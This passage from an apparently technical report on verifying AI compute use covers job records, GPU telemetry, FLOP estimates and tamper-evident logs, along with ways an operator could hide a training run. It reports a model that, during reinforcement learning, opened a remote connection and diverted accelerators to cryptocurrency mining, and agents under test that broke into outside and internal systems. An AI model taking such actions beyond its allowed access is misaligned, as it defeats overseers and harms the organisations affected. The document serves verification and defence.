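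A verifier could then compare the entries with other evidence. A repair to one node should match a fault report and perhaps a replaced part. For burn-in, the operator could agree on the test program with the verifier in advance and record its cryptographic hash, which would change if someone altered the program. The verifier would still need evidence from the machines that this program ran, because a matching hash shows only that the operator had it.

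### Limiting privileges

Many administrators have standing privileges, which they keep even when no task requires them. If three people at the ten-node site have permanent root access, any of them can start a hidden run without changing the list of who has root. If they must request root for each task, the run at least requires a request that somebody can question later.

A program can keep running after the person who started it logs out, so an administrator with root access for only ten minutes could start a run that lasts two weeks. A site that grants temporary access would also have to kill leftover processes when the access ends, as Slurm does at the end of a job, or check the node before returning it to service.

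Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before the first can use a powerful permission. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is an early public account of a large AI developer using it. OpenAI's research clusters then ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used Kubernetes to manage workloads. Staff requested access through an internal service called AccessManager. More than one person had to approve access to storage holding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and access to sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed it.

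OpenAI also required several approvals for changes to the code that set up its infrastructure. Automated checks enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day. These measures would have made it harder for one engineer to secretly change the cluster's official setup. OpenAI did not describe a similar approval rule for logging in to a node, though it may have had one. Its main concern was the theft of model weights, and an employee can train an undeclared model on company machines without taking any weights out. It also allowed exceptions to its controls if other safeguards made up for them.

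OpenAI later applied a stricter rule to its suppliers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* allows them to use root or administrator accounts only when the work technically requires it, and under an approved process for making changes. It also calls for a review of access rights at least quarterly. Such a review would find an account that should no longer exist, but it could easily miss a two-week run by someone with legitimate access.

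The 2024 account is now out of date. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company has since reduced standing privileges in its research environment, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and begun improving how it collects security logs. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own internal systems, so these powers may not stay limited to the staff who are supposed to have them.

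Two-person approval works best against a dishonest employee, who would have to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. It does little against a dishonest operator, because both approvers work for the operator. To guard against the operator, the second approver would have to be independent, such as someone from the cloud company or the verifier, but few operators would wait for outside permission to repair a broken node at night. It might be more practical to notify the verifier automatically whenever someone uses root on a node, so that the operator can't decide afterwards which sessions to mention.

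### Registration as a condition of running

All these controls are meant to limit or record work that avoids the scheduler. An operator could also make registration a condition of running, so that a workload without a record can't do anything useful. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that since November 2026, OpenAI has required research jobs to register with a central service before its models produce output for them. This requirement doesn't cover all accelerator use, because a team can train a language model on existing text without requesting output from a finished model.

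Covering training as well would require the accelerator to reject any work without a valid registration. Anyone with root access could replace a check that ran as ordinary software on the node. The check would therefore have to run in the accelerator's protected software, or in a secure processor like the one Petrie and colleagues propose, and someone other than the operator would have to control the keys. Even then, registration would not show that a job's description was true. Burn-in tests and repairs would also need registration, and a fault in the registration service could stop the whole cluster, including the machines engineers needed to repair the service.

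## How closely do job records match accelerator use?

Suppose registration works on the ten-node cluster, so every workload has a job record that nobody can change. Chen's record still shows only that Slurm reserved 48 accelerators for 336 hours. In that time, the accelerators could have done anywhere from zero to about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, the total for 48 H100s running at their advertised top speed.

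People use the word "usage" for at least five different quantities. The table gives invented but realistic figures for Chen's job.

| Quantity | Chen's job | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours allocated | 16,128 | Slurm's job record |
| Time with any program active on the chip | 98% of the allocation | NVIDIA's basic monitoring tool |
| Activity of the arithmetic units | 55% of clock cycles | Counters on the chip |
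| Operations performed | 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 50% of peak | Counters on some chips, otherwise an estimate |
| Operations useful to training | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 40% of peak | The size of the model and the number of tokens it processed |

The percentage in the last row is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. It is the number of operations the model's design requires for the tokens it processed, divided by the number the chips could have performed in the same time at peak speed.

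A training program usually performs more operations than that. To save memory, it may discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling the performance of AI systems, gives figures for Google's PaLM model, which trained on 6,144 of Google's TPU chips. The chips ran at 57.8% of peak counting all operations, but at 46.2% counting only those the model required. The first figure is a quarter higher, so a legal threshold in FLOP needs to specify which operations count.

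### Why "100% utilised" can mean very little

An NVIDIA accelerator contains many identical processors called streaming multiprocessors. The A100, which preceded the H100, has 108. Software uses the chip by sending it kernels, small programs that run on one or more of these processors.

Most people see the "GPU utilization" figure in nvidia-smi, a command that comes with NVIDIA's driver. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period (a second or less) during which at least one kernel was running. A kernel that occupies one multiprocessor therefore counts as much as one that occupies all 108.

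Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, ran an endless loop on an A100 for 20 seconds, varied the number of multiprocessors it occupied, and compared nvidia-smi's readings with those of a more detailed tool. nvidia-smi could show 100% utilisation when the loop occupied one multiprocessor and the other 107 were idle. The loop did no useful work, so an operator could run something similar to make an idle accelerator look busy.

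The more detailed tool was NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which reads counters built into the chip. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation defines one of DCGM's measures, "SM activity," as the share of time that a multiprocessor had at least one group of threads loaded, averaged over all the multiprocessors. The endless loop on one multiprocessor would score about 1%. But threads waiting for data from memory count as active, so a chip can have high SM activity and still do little arithmetic. NVIDIA says that effective use of the chip requires SM activity of at least 80%, but that reaching 80% does not guarantee it.

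"Tensor activity" is closer to what a verifier wants. It measures how often the chip's tensor cores were working, which do the matrix multiplications that make up most of AI training. But it is still an average, so a value of 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors ran at full capacity the whole time, or that all of them did for a fifth of it.

Tensor activity doesn't translate directly into FLOP either. In a demonstration in NVIDIA's documentation, a load generator keeps an A100's tensor cores active for about 93% of cycles but achieves only about 253 trillion operations per second, 81% of the advertised 312 trillion. The chip may have been running below its top clock speed. The load generator is also a better disguise than the endless loop, because it does a lot of real arithmetic, though for no purpose. A high reading is good evidence that the tensor cores were busy, but it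 can't show whether they were training a model, or which one.

### Keeping the readings

A site can store these measurements, known as telemetry, alongside its job records. Telemetry would help reveal work that bypasses the scheduler, because the counters would rise on a node that Slurm listed as idle.

Telemetry can be harder to match to jobs than to collect. Sheinberg and colleagues wrote a tool that took ten readings a second from every accelerator in a Princeton University cluster. It used less than 1% of one processor core on each node and stored about 1.5 GB per node per day. The tool ran for several months, but the researchers had a precise list of which job held which accelerator for only the last ten days, so they limited their analysis to those days. A verifier would have the same trouble if an operator kept perfect telemetry and job records but had no reliable way to join them.

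Many sites don't collect the better measurements. Sheinberg and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Weakley and others, which found that research clusters had been slow to adopt DCGM, partly because it took effort to fit into their existing monitoring. This may improve. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, a set of slides from RWTH Aachen University by Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), recommends a newer interface that offers more detailed data than nvidia-smi without the additional software that DCGM needs. For now, some operators will probably have only the nvidia-smi figure to give a verifier who asks for utilisation data.

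Telemetry can also have gaps for legitimate reasons. NVIDIA's debugging tools need the same counters as DCGM, so NVIDIA recommends that engineers pause DCGM's collection while using the tools. The pause affects every client of that DCGM service and leaves blanks in the log until someone resumes collection. An operator that wanted to hide a run could pause collection and claim to be debugging. A gap of a few hours would be unremarkable, but a two-week gap on six nodes would need a good explanation.

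Reading the counters requires administrator privileges, and anyone with those privileges can also stop the collection or alter the stored data. Sending the readings elsewhere only partly solves this problem. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, for example, uses an agent to gather machine details and regular DCGM readings from each enrolled machine, according to the company's *Data Collection Rationale*. But the agent runs on the machine, where a user with root access can interfere with it, and the operator could leave some machines unenrolled.

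*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers whether regulators could build on the H100's existing counters, which track FLOP, instructions and data traffic. Ansari rates this the cheapest form of on-chip metering, since the hardware already exists, but also the weakest against an adversary, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging. Telemetry is therefore useful against an ordinary user or a careless operator, but an operator that controls the nodes can falsify it along with the job records.

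### From chip-hours to FLOP

Without trustworthy telemetry, a verifier can still estimate the computation from the job record:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The first two numbers are in the job record, and the manufacturer publishes the third. The verifier has to get utilisation, here meaning MFU, from another source.

Meta has published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model to work the formula backwards. Meta's model card puts the training at 30.84 million H100-hours. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format for which Meta reports its utilisation. At peak speed, the hours would give

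(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, puts the training budget at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing this by the peak figure gives an average utilisation of about 35%.

These figures are reasonably consistent. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, training took at least 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used up to 16,384 accelerators, and at that number, 30.84 million chip-hours would take 78 days. That is plausible, since the report describes a 54-day period within the run.

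The report gives an MFU of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training, which is higher than 35%. Interruptions probably explain some of the difference. The run stopped 466 times in those 54 days, and Meta says only that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. If the share was 90%, the reported MFU would equal 34% to 39% of what the chips could have done in the elapsed time. The model card's hours may also include work that the FLOP figure leaves out, such as abandoned attempts or the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

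A verifier who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. A guess of 20% would give 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a guess of 50% would give 5.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could exploit this uncertainty by declaring a model that needed 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and saying that the run was inefficient, at 20% utilisation. If the accelerators had really run at 35%, they would have performed another 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the job record would be the same. That is enough to train an undeclared model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which, as Ansari notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities".

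### What utilisation should a verifier assume?

A verifier who wants to rule out a hidden run should assume that the accelerators were highly utilized. In Chen's case, the verifier can easily rule out the 70-billion-parameter run, because it would need more than twice the 5.7 × 10²² FLOP that the accelerators could do at top speed.

This ceiling depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8, an 8-bit format, which is twice the BF16 figure. With FP8, Chen's ceiling would rise to about 1.15 × 10²³ FLOP, just short of the 1.26 × 10²³ the run would need. The job record doesn't include the number format, so a cautious verifier should assume the fastest format that the chip supports and a developer could plausibly train with.

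For larger allocations, assuming 100% utilisation would raise too many false alarms. Published runs suggest more realistic figures. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project that trained language models on filtered data, measured an average of 558 trillion operations per second on each H100. This was 56% of the advertised peak, but 70% of 794.5 trillion operations per second, an estimate of the fastest matrix multiplication achievable in practice. A verifier who receives a utilisation percentage from an operator therefore needs to know which maximum speed the operator used to calculate it.

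At the other end of the range, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for training on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, or 18% after accounting for restarts. Median utilisation was 13.7% in a later stage of the same training, which used longer texts.

| Training run | Chip | MFU | Useful operations per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, later stage | B300 | 13.7% | 308 trillion |
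| Beam, main stage, running steadily | B300 | 21% | 473 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 38–43% | 380–430 trillion |
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100 | 56% | 558 trillion |

Utilisation percentages can be misleading without the type of chip. In its main stage, Beam had about half of Llama's utilisation but did more useful arithmetic per chip, because Beam's B300s have more than twice the peak speed of Llama's H100s. A low percentage on a new chip is therefore weak evidence that a job was small.

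For training on H100s in BF16, a verifier might assume 60% utilisation, slightly above the best run in the table. An operator that says its run was much less efficient should be able to support this with the training program's log, which normally shows how long each training step took. The verifier can then calculate the useful FLOP from the number of tokens per step and the size of the model. NVIDIA publishes this calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. Its count of the operations for each 8,192-token sequence is about 9% higher than the six-operations rule gives, because the rule leaves out part of the model's attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in a text to one another. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about utilisation. But the log comes from the operator's own software, so the verifier would need some way to confirm that the training steps took place.

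### What researchers have measured on whole clusters

Meta and *Deep Ignorance* report runs that their teams chose and tuned. The average job on a shared cluster uses its accelerators far less than those runs did.

Sheinberg and colleagues describe a 2019 study of Philly, a Microsoft cluster used mainly for deep learning, as one of the first to report considerable underuse of accelerators. The study attributed this largely to slow networks and to jobs that need all their accelerators to be available at the same time. Helios, a 2021 study, found low utilisation in several production clusters. Both studies took a reading every 100 seconds and used the same crude measure as nvidia-smi, so they probably overestimated how much of each chip was in use.

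*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarises a study of production records from Alibaba. The cluster had plenty of idle accelerators in total, but they were scattered across machines, lacked matching processors or were in the wrong part of the network. Others sat idle because users had reserved them. *Ineffective Occupancy* also describes work on "ghost occupancy" in Kubernetes, where accelerators are allocated but do nothing useful.

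The Princeton study, the most detailed recent one, covers 7,399 jobs from 150 users over ten days in autumn 2024, on a cluster of 89 nodes with 319 A100s. Average compute utilisation across the cluster was 29%, even though the median single-accelerator job waited nearly two hours to start. Half of the jobs averaged less than 5% SM activity. About 18% of jobs never used their accelerators, but most of these lasted less than a minute, and together they held less than 3% of the reserved accelerator time.

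*DeepShare* (2026) reports a similar result from a university cluster with 58 nodes and 219 accelerators, a mix of A100s and older V100s. Compute utilisation averaged 19.8% over a week of DCGM readings. The accelerators were divided among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. Users tended to submit jobs in daytime bursts that used up their group's quota, and the allocations then stood idle until the next busy period. *DeepShare* also cites studies of production clusters that put overall utilisation between 25% and 52%.

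These figures are a poor guide to a company that trains large models. Chemists and chemical engineers accounted for about 61% of the reserved time on the Princeton cluster, and computer scientists for 5%. Only seven of the 7,399 jobs used more than one node. One of those, probably an AI training job on 16 accelerators, gives a better idea of what large runs look like. Its accelerators were idle for one second in every seven, apparently while they waited for data from the other nodes. This pattern repeated almost unchanged for 12 hours.

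The studies show that low utilisation is common on honestly run clusters, which gives a dishonest operator an excuse. Suppose all the declared work on the ten-node cluster would fit on four nodes. The operator could give each job more accelerators than it needed, so that the job records accounted for all ten nodes throughout June. It could then run a hidden training program on the spare accelerators inside those allocations. Each record would have the right user, nodes and times, and the verifier would see a fully allocated cluster with inefficient users.

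An operator could do this even without spare accelerators, since an NVIDIA chip can run several programs at once, and some chip models can be split into as many as seven separate parts. Telemetry would help if the verifier could trust it, because a job that supposedly used its accelerators poorly should not show 60% tensor activity for two weeks. Without telemetry, the verifier could ask the operator to rerun a sample of declared jobs on fewer accelerators. If a job finished just as quickly on two nodes as on six, the operator would have to explain why it had reserved the other four.

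### When the allocation is true but the description isn't

An operator can also report the allocation correctly but describe the work wrongly, since job names are free text and one allocation can contain many experiments, as with Ray. Even an honest operator may struggle to choose the right description when one job includes both training and inference. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on its ROME model, describes reinforcement learning in which the model attempts many tasks, the system scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is a form of inference, and earlier studies cited in the report found that it takes roughly 70% of the total time. ROME's training software can also move accelerators between inference and training during a run. It starts with all of them on inference, moves some to training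 once enough attempts are ready, and later moves them back.

An operator could truthfully say that most of the chip-hours in such a run went to inference, even though the whole run served to train a model. This weakens any rule that exempts inference from reporting. The mix of inference and training also complicates the FLOP estimate. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, so a verifier who applied the training rule to every generated token would overestimate the computation spent generating them by a factor of three. Ignoring those tokens would leave out most of the work in some runs.

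Software can help identify what a job was doing from its telemetry. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power use, network traffic and accelerator activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested them against an operator that disguises its workload. Detecting training also doesn't show which model was trained, so these classifiers would not expose an operator that trained an undeclared model in an allocation it had declared as training.

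The ROME report describes a case in which accelerators were used for something other than their assigned work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers where the team was training the model. The traffic included attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker.

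The violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system and training logs, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. Although its tasks called for neither, the model had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and diverted training accelerators to cryptocurrency mining.

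The job records presumably wouldn't have revealed the mining. They would have shown a training job on the right nodes, submitted by someone entitled to run it. The team didn't know about the mining either, so nobody had lied about the job's purpose. The nvidia-smi figure might not have helped, because a chip that mines cryptocurrency is as busy by that measure as one that trains a model. Mining generally doesn't use the tensor cores, so a drop in tensor activity might have exposed it, but reinforcement learning already makes a chip's activity rise and fall, so the drop might not have stood out.

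The team's first warning came from the firewall, and the training logs then helped identify the cause. A miner normally has to communicate with the outside world to earn anything, so a firewall can detect its traffic. A hidden training run, however, could read its data from the cluster's own storage and save the finished model there, without sending any traffic through the firewall.

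## Can changes to the records be detected?

Alibaba's team could trace the mining because its logs were intact when it compared them with the firewall's alerts. A verifier can't assume that Slurm's job records are intact. They are usually stored in an ordinary MySQL or MariaDB database, and SchedMD's instructions give Slurm's database account full rights over it. The account's password is in a configuration file that root can read. Anyone with the password can change or delete a row without going through Slurm.

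A changed row would not look odd, either. Slurm itself creates a job's row when the job starts and fills in the end time later, and administrators sometimes have to repair the records of runaway jobs. The database shows only the current version of each row. (Databases can keep their own log of changes, but the same administrator can usually turn it off or delete it.)

Someone who wants to hide Chen's job 48213 from a verifier could do any of four things:

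- alter the record, for example by changing the name from "pretrain-large" to "customer-inference"
- delete the record and leave the ones before and after it
- cut off the end of the log, removing 48213 and everything later
- never write the record, for example by starting the run without the scheduler

Computer scientists have designed tamper-evident logs, which make later changes detectable. These logs work well for detecting altered or deleted records, but it is harder to detect that someone has cut off the end of the log. They also cannot reveal events that were never recorded.

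### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the data gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash under modern functions such as SHA-256. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it.

Suppose the logging software writes an entry whenever a job starts. The four entries below, from the morning of 8 June, and the hashes are invented. Real hashes would be 64 characters long.

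| Time | Entry | What the software hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | 48211, eval-test, 1 node | The entry | 3fa9 |
| 09:07 | 48212, clean-data, 2 nodes | 3fa9 and the entry | c210 |
| 09:14 | 48213, pretrain-large, 6 nodes | c210 and the entry | 81d7 |
| 09:31 | 48214, serve-test, 1 node | 81d7 and the entry | e46b |

If an administrator changes the name of job 48213, its hash changes from 81d7 to, say, 09be. The hash for job 48214 depends on that hash, so it changes too, perhaps to 5d32. Deleting job 48213 would also change the hash for 48214, because it would then depend on c210 instead of 81d7.

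The administrator can recalculate all the later hashes in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be consistent. A chain that only the operator holds is therefore weak evidence. But suppose the operator sent the verifier a message at 10:00 giving the number of entries so far, four, and the latest hash, e46b. The altered chain ends in 5d32, so the verifier can tell that someone has changed it. Such a message is an outside commitment. With its single hash, the verifier can detect later changes to any entry up to that point.

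Deleting entries from the end of the chain is harder to detect. If the administrator removes 48213 and 48214, the two remaining entries still form a valid chain ending in c210. The verifier who received e46b will notice, but a verifier whose last commitment was c210, from 09:10, will not.

If someone starts the run by hand, the chain never includes job 48213. The software hashes the next job's entry together with c210, and the operator sends the result to the verifier at 10:00. Every later check succeeds because nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it.

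### Keys that the machine throws away

Sending commitments requires contact with the verifier. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) is about protecting the log on a device, such as an electronic wallet, that is only occasionally in contact with a trusted machine, for example when a bank inspects it.

In their design, the two machines start with the same secret key. After each entry, the logging machine uses its current key to calculate a tag for the latest hash in the chain, and no one can produce the right tag without that key. The machine then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. Hashing can't be reversed, so someone who takes over the machine at 09:20 finds the key for the fourth entry but can't work out the key for the third. They can change the third entry but can't give it a valid tag. The trusted machine still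 has the original key, so it can calculate all the later keys and check every tag.

An intruder can still delete the latest entries, and the tags on the remaining entries will be valid. The intruder can't write replacements because the old keys are gone, and on a busy cluster a log that stopped would soon look strange, but the verifier may not check it promptly. Schneier and Kelsey's design has a special closing entry, so a finished log without one is suspect. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes another remedy, in which the machine keeps one combined tag for the whole log. To match the shortened log, the intruder would need an earlier version of that tag, which the machine has overwritten.

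This remedy depends on how the machine stores its tags. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, saves its tags unencrypted beside the entries, so an attacker can cut the log back to any earlier entry and reuse the tag that was current then. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the tags it saves.

Crashes can also hide tampering. A crash can erase whatever was in temporary memory, including recent entries and tags, so an attacker could delete the end of a log, crash the machine and make the missing entries look like crash damage. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* reports that the researchers who first described this attack showed that every secure logging system at the time was vulnerable to it. Slurm's controller can also lose the latest submissions in a crash, so an operator would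 have an innocent explanation for missing records.

Replacing keys works best when the machine is trustworthy at first and someone takes it over later, as when a dishonest employee gains administrator access after logging has begun. It works poorly against a dishonest operator, who sets up the machine and can copy the first key before the machine erases it, then use the copy to retag the whole log at any time. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey acknowledged this kind of limit, saying that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

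The operator may object that a verifier with the first key could forge entries too. Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures, which anyone can check without being able to produce them.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a simple hash chain, the verifier has to follow the chain from that entry to the latest commitment, which is slow for a long log. A Merkle tree gives the same protection with much shorter proofs.

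The software hashes each of the four entries above separately. It then hashes the results for 48211 and 48212 together, does the same for 48213 and 48214, and hashes those two results together. The last hash is the root, and changing any entry changes it. To prove that 48213 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, the hash for 48214, and the combined hash for 48211 and 48212. The verifier uses these to recalculate the root and compares it with the one the operator committed to earlier. This proof needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of a million records (about 2²⁰) therefore needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

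Crosby and Wallach built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). The proof that a given event was in the log was 3 KB, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. Unlike Schneier and Kelsey, they assumed that the machine keeping the log might be dishonest from the start, which is closer to the case of an operator trying to deceive.

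Their system offers two kinds of proof. A membership proof, like the one for 48213, shows that a particular entry is in the log. An incremental proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, with any new entries at the end. An operator that deleted an old entry could not produce a valid incremental proof from the old root to the new one.

The membership proof can show that job 48213 is in the log, but it is the less useful proof for finding out whether anything is missing, because a dishonest operator will never offer a proof about a job it has left out. The verifier should ask for all the entries and recalculate the root from them, which takes little computation at the scale of job records. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, reports that recalculating the root for a million entries from their stored hashes took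 about 1.4 seconds, or 1.9 seconds including the database.

The verifier also needs to receive the number of entries along with each root. NovaFabric's older logs filled out an uneven tree by repeating its last part, so a log with entries a, b and c had the same root as one with a, b, c and c. In a job log, an operator might use such a flaw to count a real job twice and hide chip-hours used for something else, though a repeated job number should be easy to spot. NovaFabric's newer roots also cover the size of the tree.

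Crosby and Wallach's design also helps with routine purging. The software can attach a property to each entry and summarise it at every branch of the tree. If each branch held the largest number of chip-hours used by any job below it, an operator could delete old records of small jobs and prove that it had deleted no large ones. The deletion rule would have to be agreed in advance, and the proof would still depend on the chip-hours the operator originally recorded.

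### What tamper-evidence costs

Zhao and colleagues measured much higher processing overhead than these figures because they were logging system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. A busy server makes a very large number of them. In their tests, an earlier tamper-evident system called QuickLog2 added between 16% and 895% to the processor time that the tested programs used. Under heavy load, it also lost between 31% and 98% of the log data, while their own system, Nitro, lost at most about 2%.

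A job log is tiny by comparison. A cluster that ran a million jobs a month, with one entry for each start and one for each end, would write less than one entry per second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 per second on one processor core in 2009, so processing load is a weak reason to leave job records unprotected. But a verifier who logged every program started on every node, to catch work run outside the scheduler, would be closer to the conditions in which QuickLog2 lost most of its data.

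### Commitments to an outside party

All of these methods need something that the operator can't change afterwards. This could be a complete copy of the log on the verifier's machine, or just a hash. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that doing so requires a medium nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

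A complete copy is better evidence, because the verifier can restore a deleted record from it, whereas a hash only shows that something has changed. But operators may not want outsiders to see job names, users and the timing of every experiment. A hash reveals almost none of this, as long as the software adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, so that the verifier can't guess likely entries and check whether their hashes match. Cankaya and colleagues' design for monitoring a data centre's network traffic also gives the verifier only hashes, and the operator has to keep the underlying data for as long as it wants to be able to show that it complied.

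Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells something similar in CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's account. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that every hour the service produces a digest file, which contains a hash of each log file from that hour and the signature of the previous digest. AWS signs the digest with its own private key, so a customer who edits a log file can't produce a matching digest. The digests can also show that a given period had no log files. A cluster operator should likewise send a commitment every hour, even if no jobs start or finish, so that the verifier can tell whether there was nothing to record or the records were deleted.

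AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describes a check that starts with the newest digest and works backwards, verifying each earlier digest against the signature stored in the one after it. No later digest holds the newest one's signature, so someone who checks the files offline must either have saved that signature separately or start with the previous hour's digest.

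An operator could also keep two logs, each with its own consistent commitments, and show a different one to each verifier. To detect this, Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the commitments they receive, or that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that each machine record other machines' latest hashes in its own log. This would add little if one operator owned all the machines, but it would help between a developer and the cloud company it rents from, because the two would have to falsify their logs together.

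The table assumes that the attacker is an administrator who controls the logging machine by the time of the change.

| Method | Altering | Deleting | Cutting off the end | Never writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary database | Not detected | Perhaps a gap in job numbers | Not detected | Not detected |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree that only the operator holds | Not detected if the administrator recalculates it | Same | Not detected | Not detected |
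| Replaced keys | Detected for entries before the takeover | Same | Detected only with a combined tag or closing entry | Not detected |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree with outside commitments | Detected for entries before the last commitment | Same | Same | Not detected |
| Outside copy of each entry | Detected, and the original survives | Same | Same | Not detected |

### What an hour or a day leaves open

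An administrator who controls the logging machine can rewrite any entry made since the last commitment until the operator sends the next one. Chen's job started at 09:14, so the administrator would have 46 minutes to remove its entry without leaving a trace if commitments were hourly, and nearly 15 hours if they were sent daily at midnight.

Either hourly or daily commitments would be enough to catch someone who decided on 22 June, after the run had finished, that it had been a mistake and tried to change the record. By then the entry from 8 June would be part of hundreds of hourly commitments or 14 daily ones. The software has to write an entry when a job starts, because if it waited until the end, a two-week run would be missing from the commitments for two weeks. Later corrections, such as a repaired end time, should be new entries that leave the old ones in place.

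The interval matters more on a large cluster, because more computation fits inside it.

| Cluster | Chip-hours between hourly commitments | Chip-hours between daily commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nodes, 80 accelerators | 80 | 1,920 |
| SAKURAONE, 800 accelerators | 800 | 19,200 |
| 10,000 accelerators | 10,000 | 240,000 |

The 70-billion-parameter run needed about 87,500 chip-hours. On 10,000 accelerators at the same rate, it would take less than nine hours. An administrator could start it after midnight, let it finish, and delete both of its entries before the next daily commitment. With hourly commitments, the run would not fit between one commitment and the next.

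The team could still split the run into pieces. On the ten-node cluster with daily commitments, it could train for just under 24 hours at a time, save the model, delete the entries before midnight and start again. Fourteen such jobs would do nearly as much work as Chen's two-week run. With hourly commitments, the team would need more than 300 jobs and as many deletions, and each restart would waste part of its hour. That might discourage an employee acting alone, but an operator could automate the process.

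An operator has little reason to wait even an hour between commitments. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a logging machine with a reliable and constant connection to a trusted machine can send each entry as it writes it. Job records are small and infrequent, so most clusters could do this, or at least send a hash of each entry, which would shrink the window for undetected changes to seconds. The connection will sometimes fail, and the verifier should treat everything between the last commitment before a failure and the first one after it as open to change. If the connection often failed for a day at a time, even hourly commitments would add little protection.

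Even with no delay, a commitment only fixes what the operator chose to write. An administrator can record that Chen's job ended at 10:05 on 8 June and let it run for another two weeks. The false end time would go to the verifier at 11:00, and after that it would be as hard to change as a true one. An operator that plans a hidden run in advance can therefore leave it out of the records, or describe it falsely, from the beginning without breaking any commitments. Commitments do stop the operator from waiting to decide what to falsify until it knows which questions the verifier is asking.

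### Gaps in job numbers

Judging by what they publish, few operators send outside parties commitments to their job logs. A verifier with an ordinary Slurm database might instead look for missing job numbers. Slurm normally numbers jobs in order, so if the records skip from 48212 to 48214, somebody may have deleted 48213.

A gap can also have innocent causes. Slurm may have dropped the messages about a job while the database was down, or a listing may omit a half-written record like the one that puzzled Abele. Purging removes old numbers in bulk, and while a site has the "nojobs" setting on, jobs should keep receiving numbers but the database will store none of them. Job arrays, which run one script many times, can look like gaps because the usual listing shows all the tasks under one number with a suffix, while Slurm has given each task its own number.

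Records can also be missing without leaving a gap in the job numbers. According to Wickberg's SchedMD announcement of three Slurm security updates, version 23.11.11 fixed a bug that could merge the entries of a requeued job if all its nodes had failed at the same time. A long training run that restarted this way might appear to have had fewer attempts than it did, even though its job number was in the list.

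Suppose the ten-node cluster ran 3,000 jobs in June and 30 job numbers are missing for innocent reasons. Deleting the record of Chen's job would make it 31. The verifier cannot tell from the missing numbers that Chen's job used 28% of the month's capacity, while the other 30 may have used almost none. If the operator can explain 25 of the gaps from its records of database failures, the other six are worth asking about, but they don't prove that anyone deliberately deleted a record.

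A careful administrator won't leave a gap, because editing row 48213 to describe a two-minute test on one node is just as easy as deleting it. Other traces of the job number, such as the name of an output file or an email that Slurm sent to Chen, may contradict the edit, but the verifier would have to know where to look. If the administrator cuts off the end of the log, there are no later numbers to reveal the gap.

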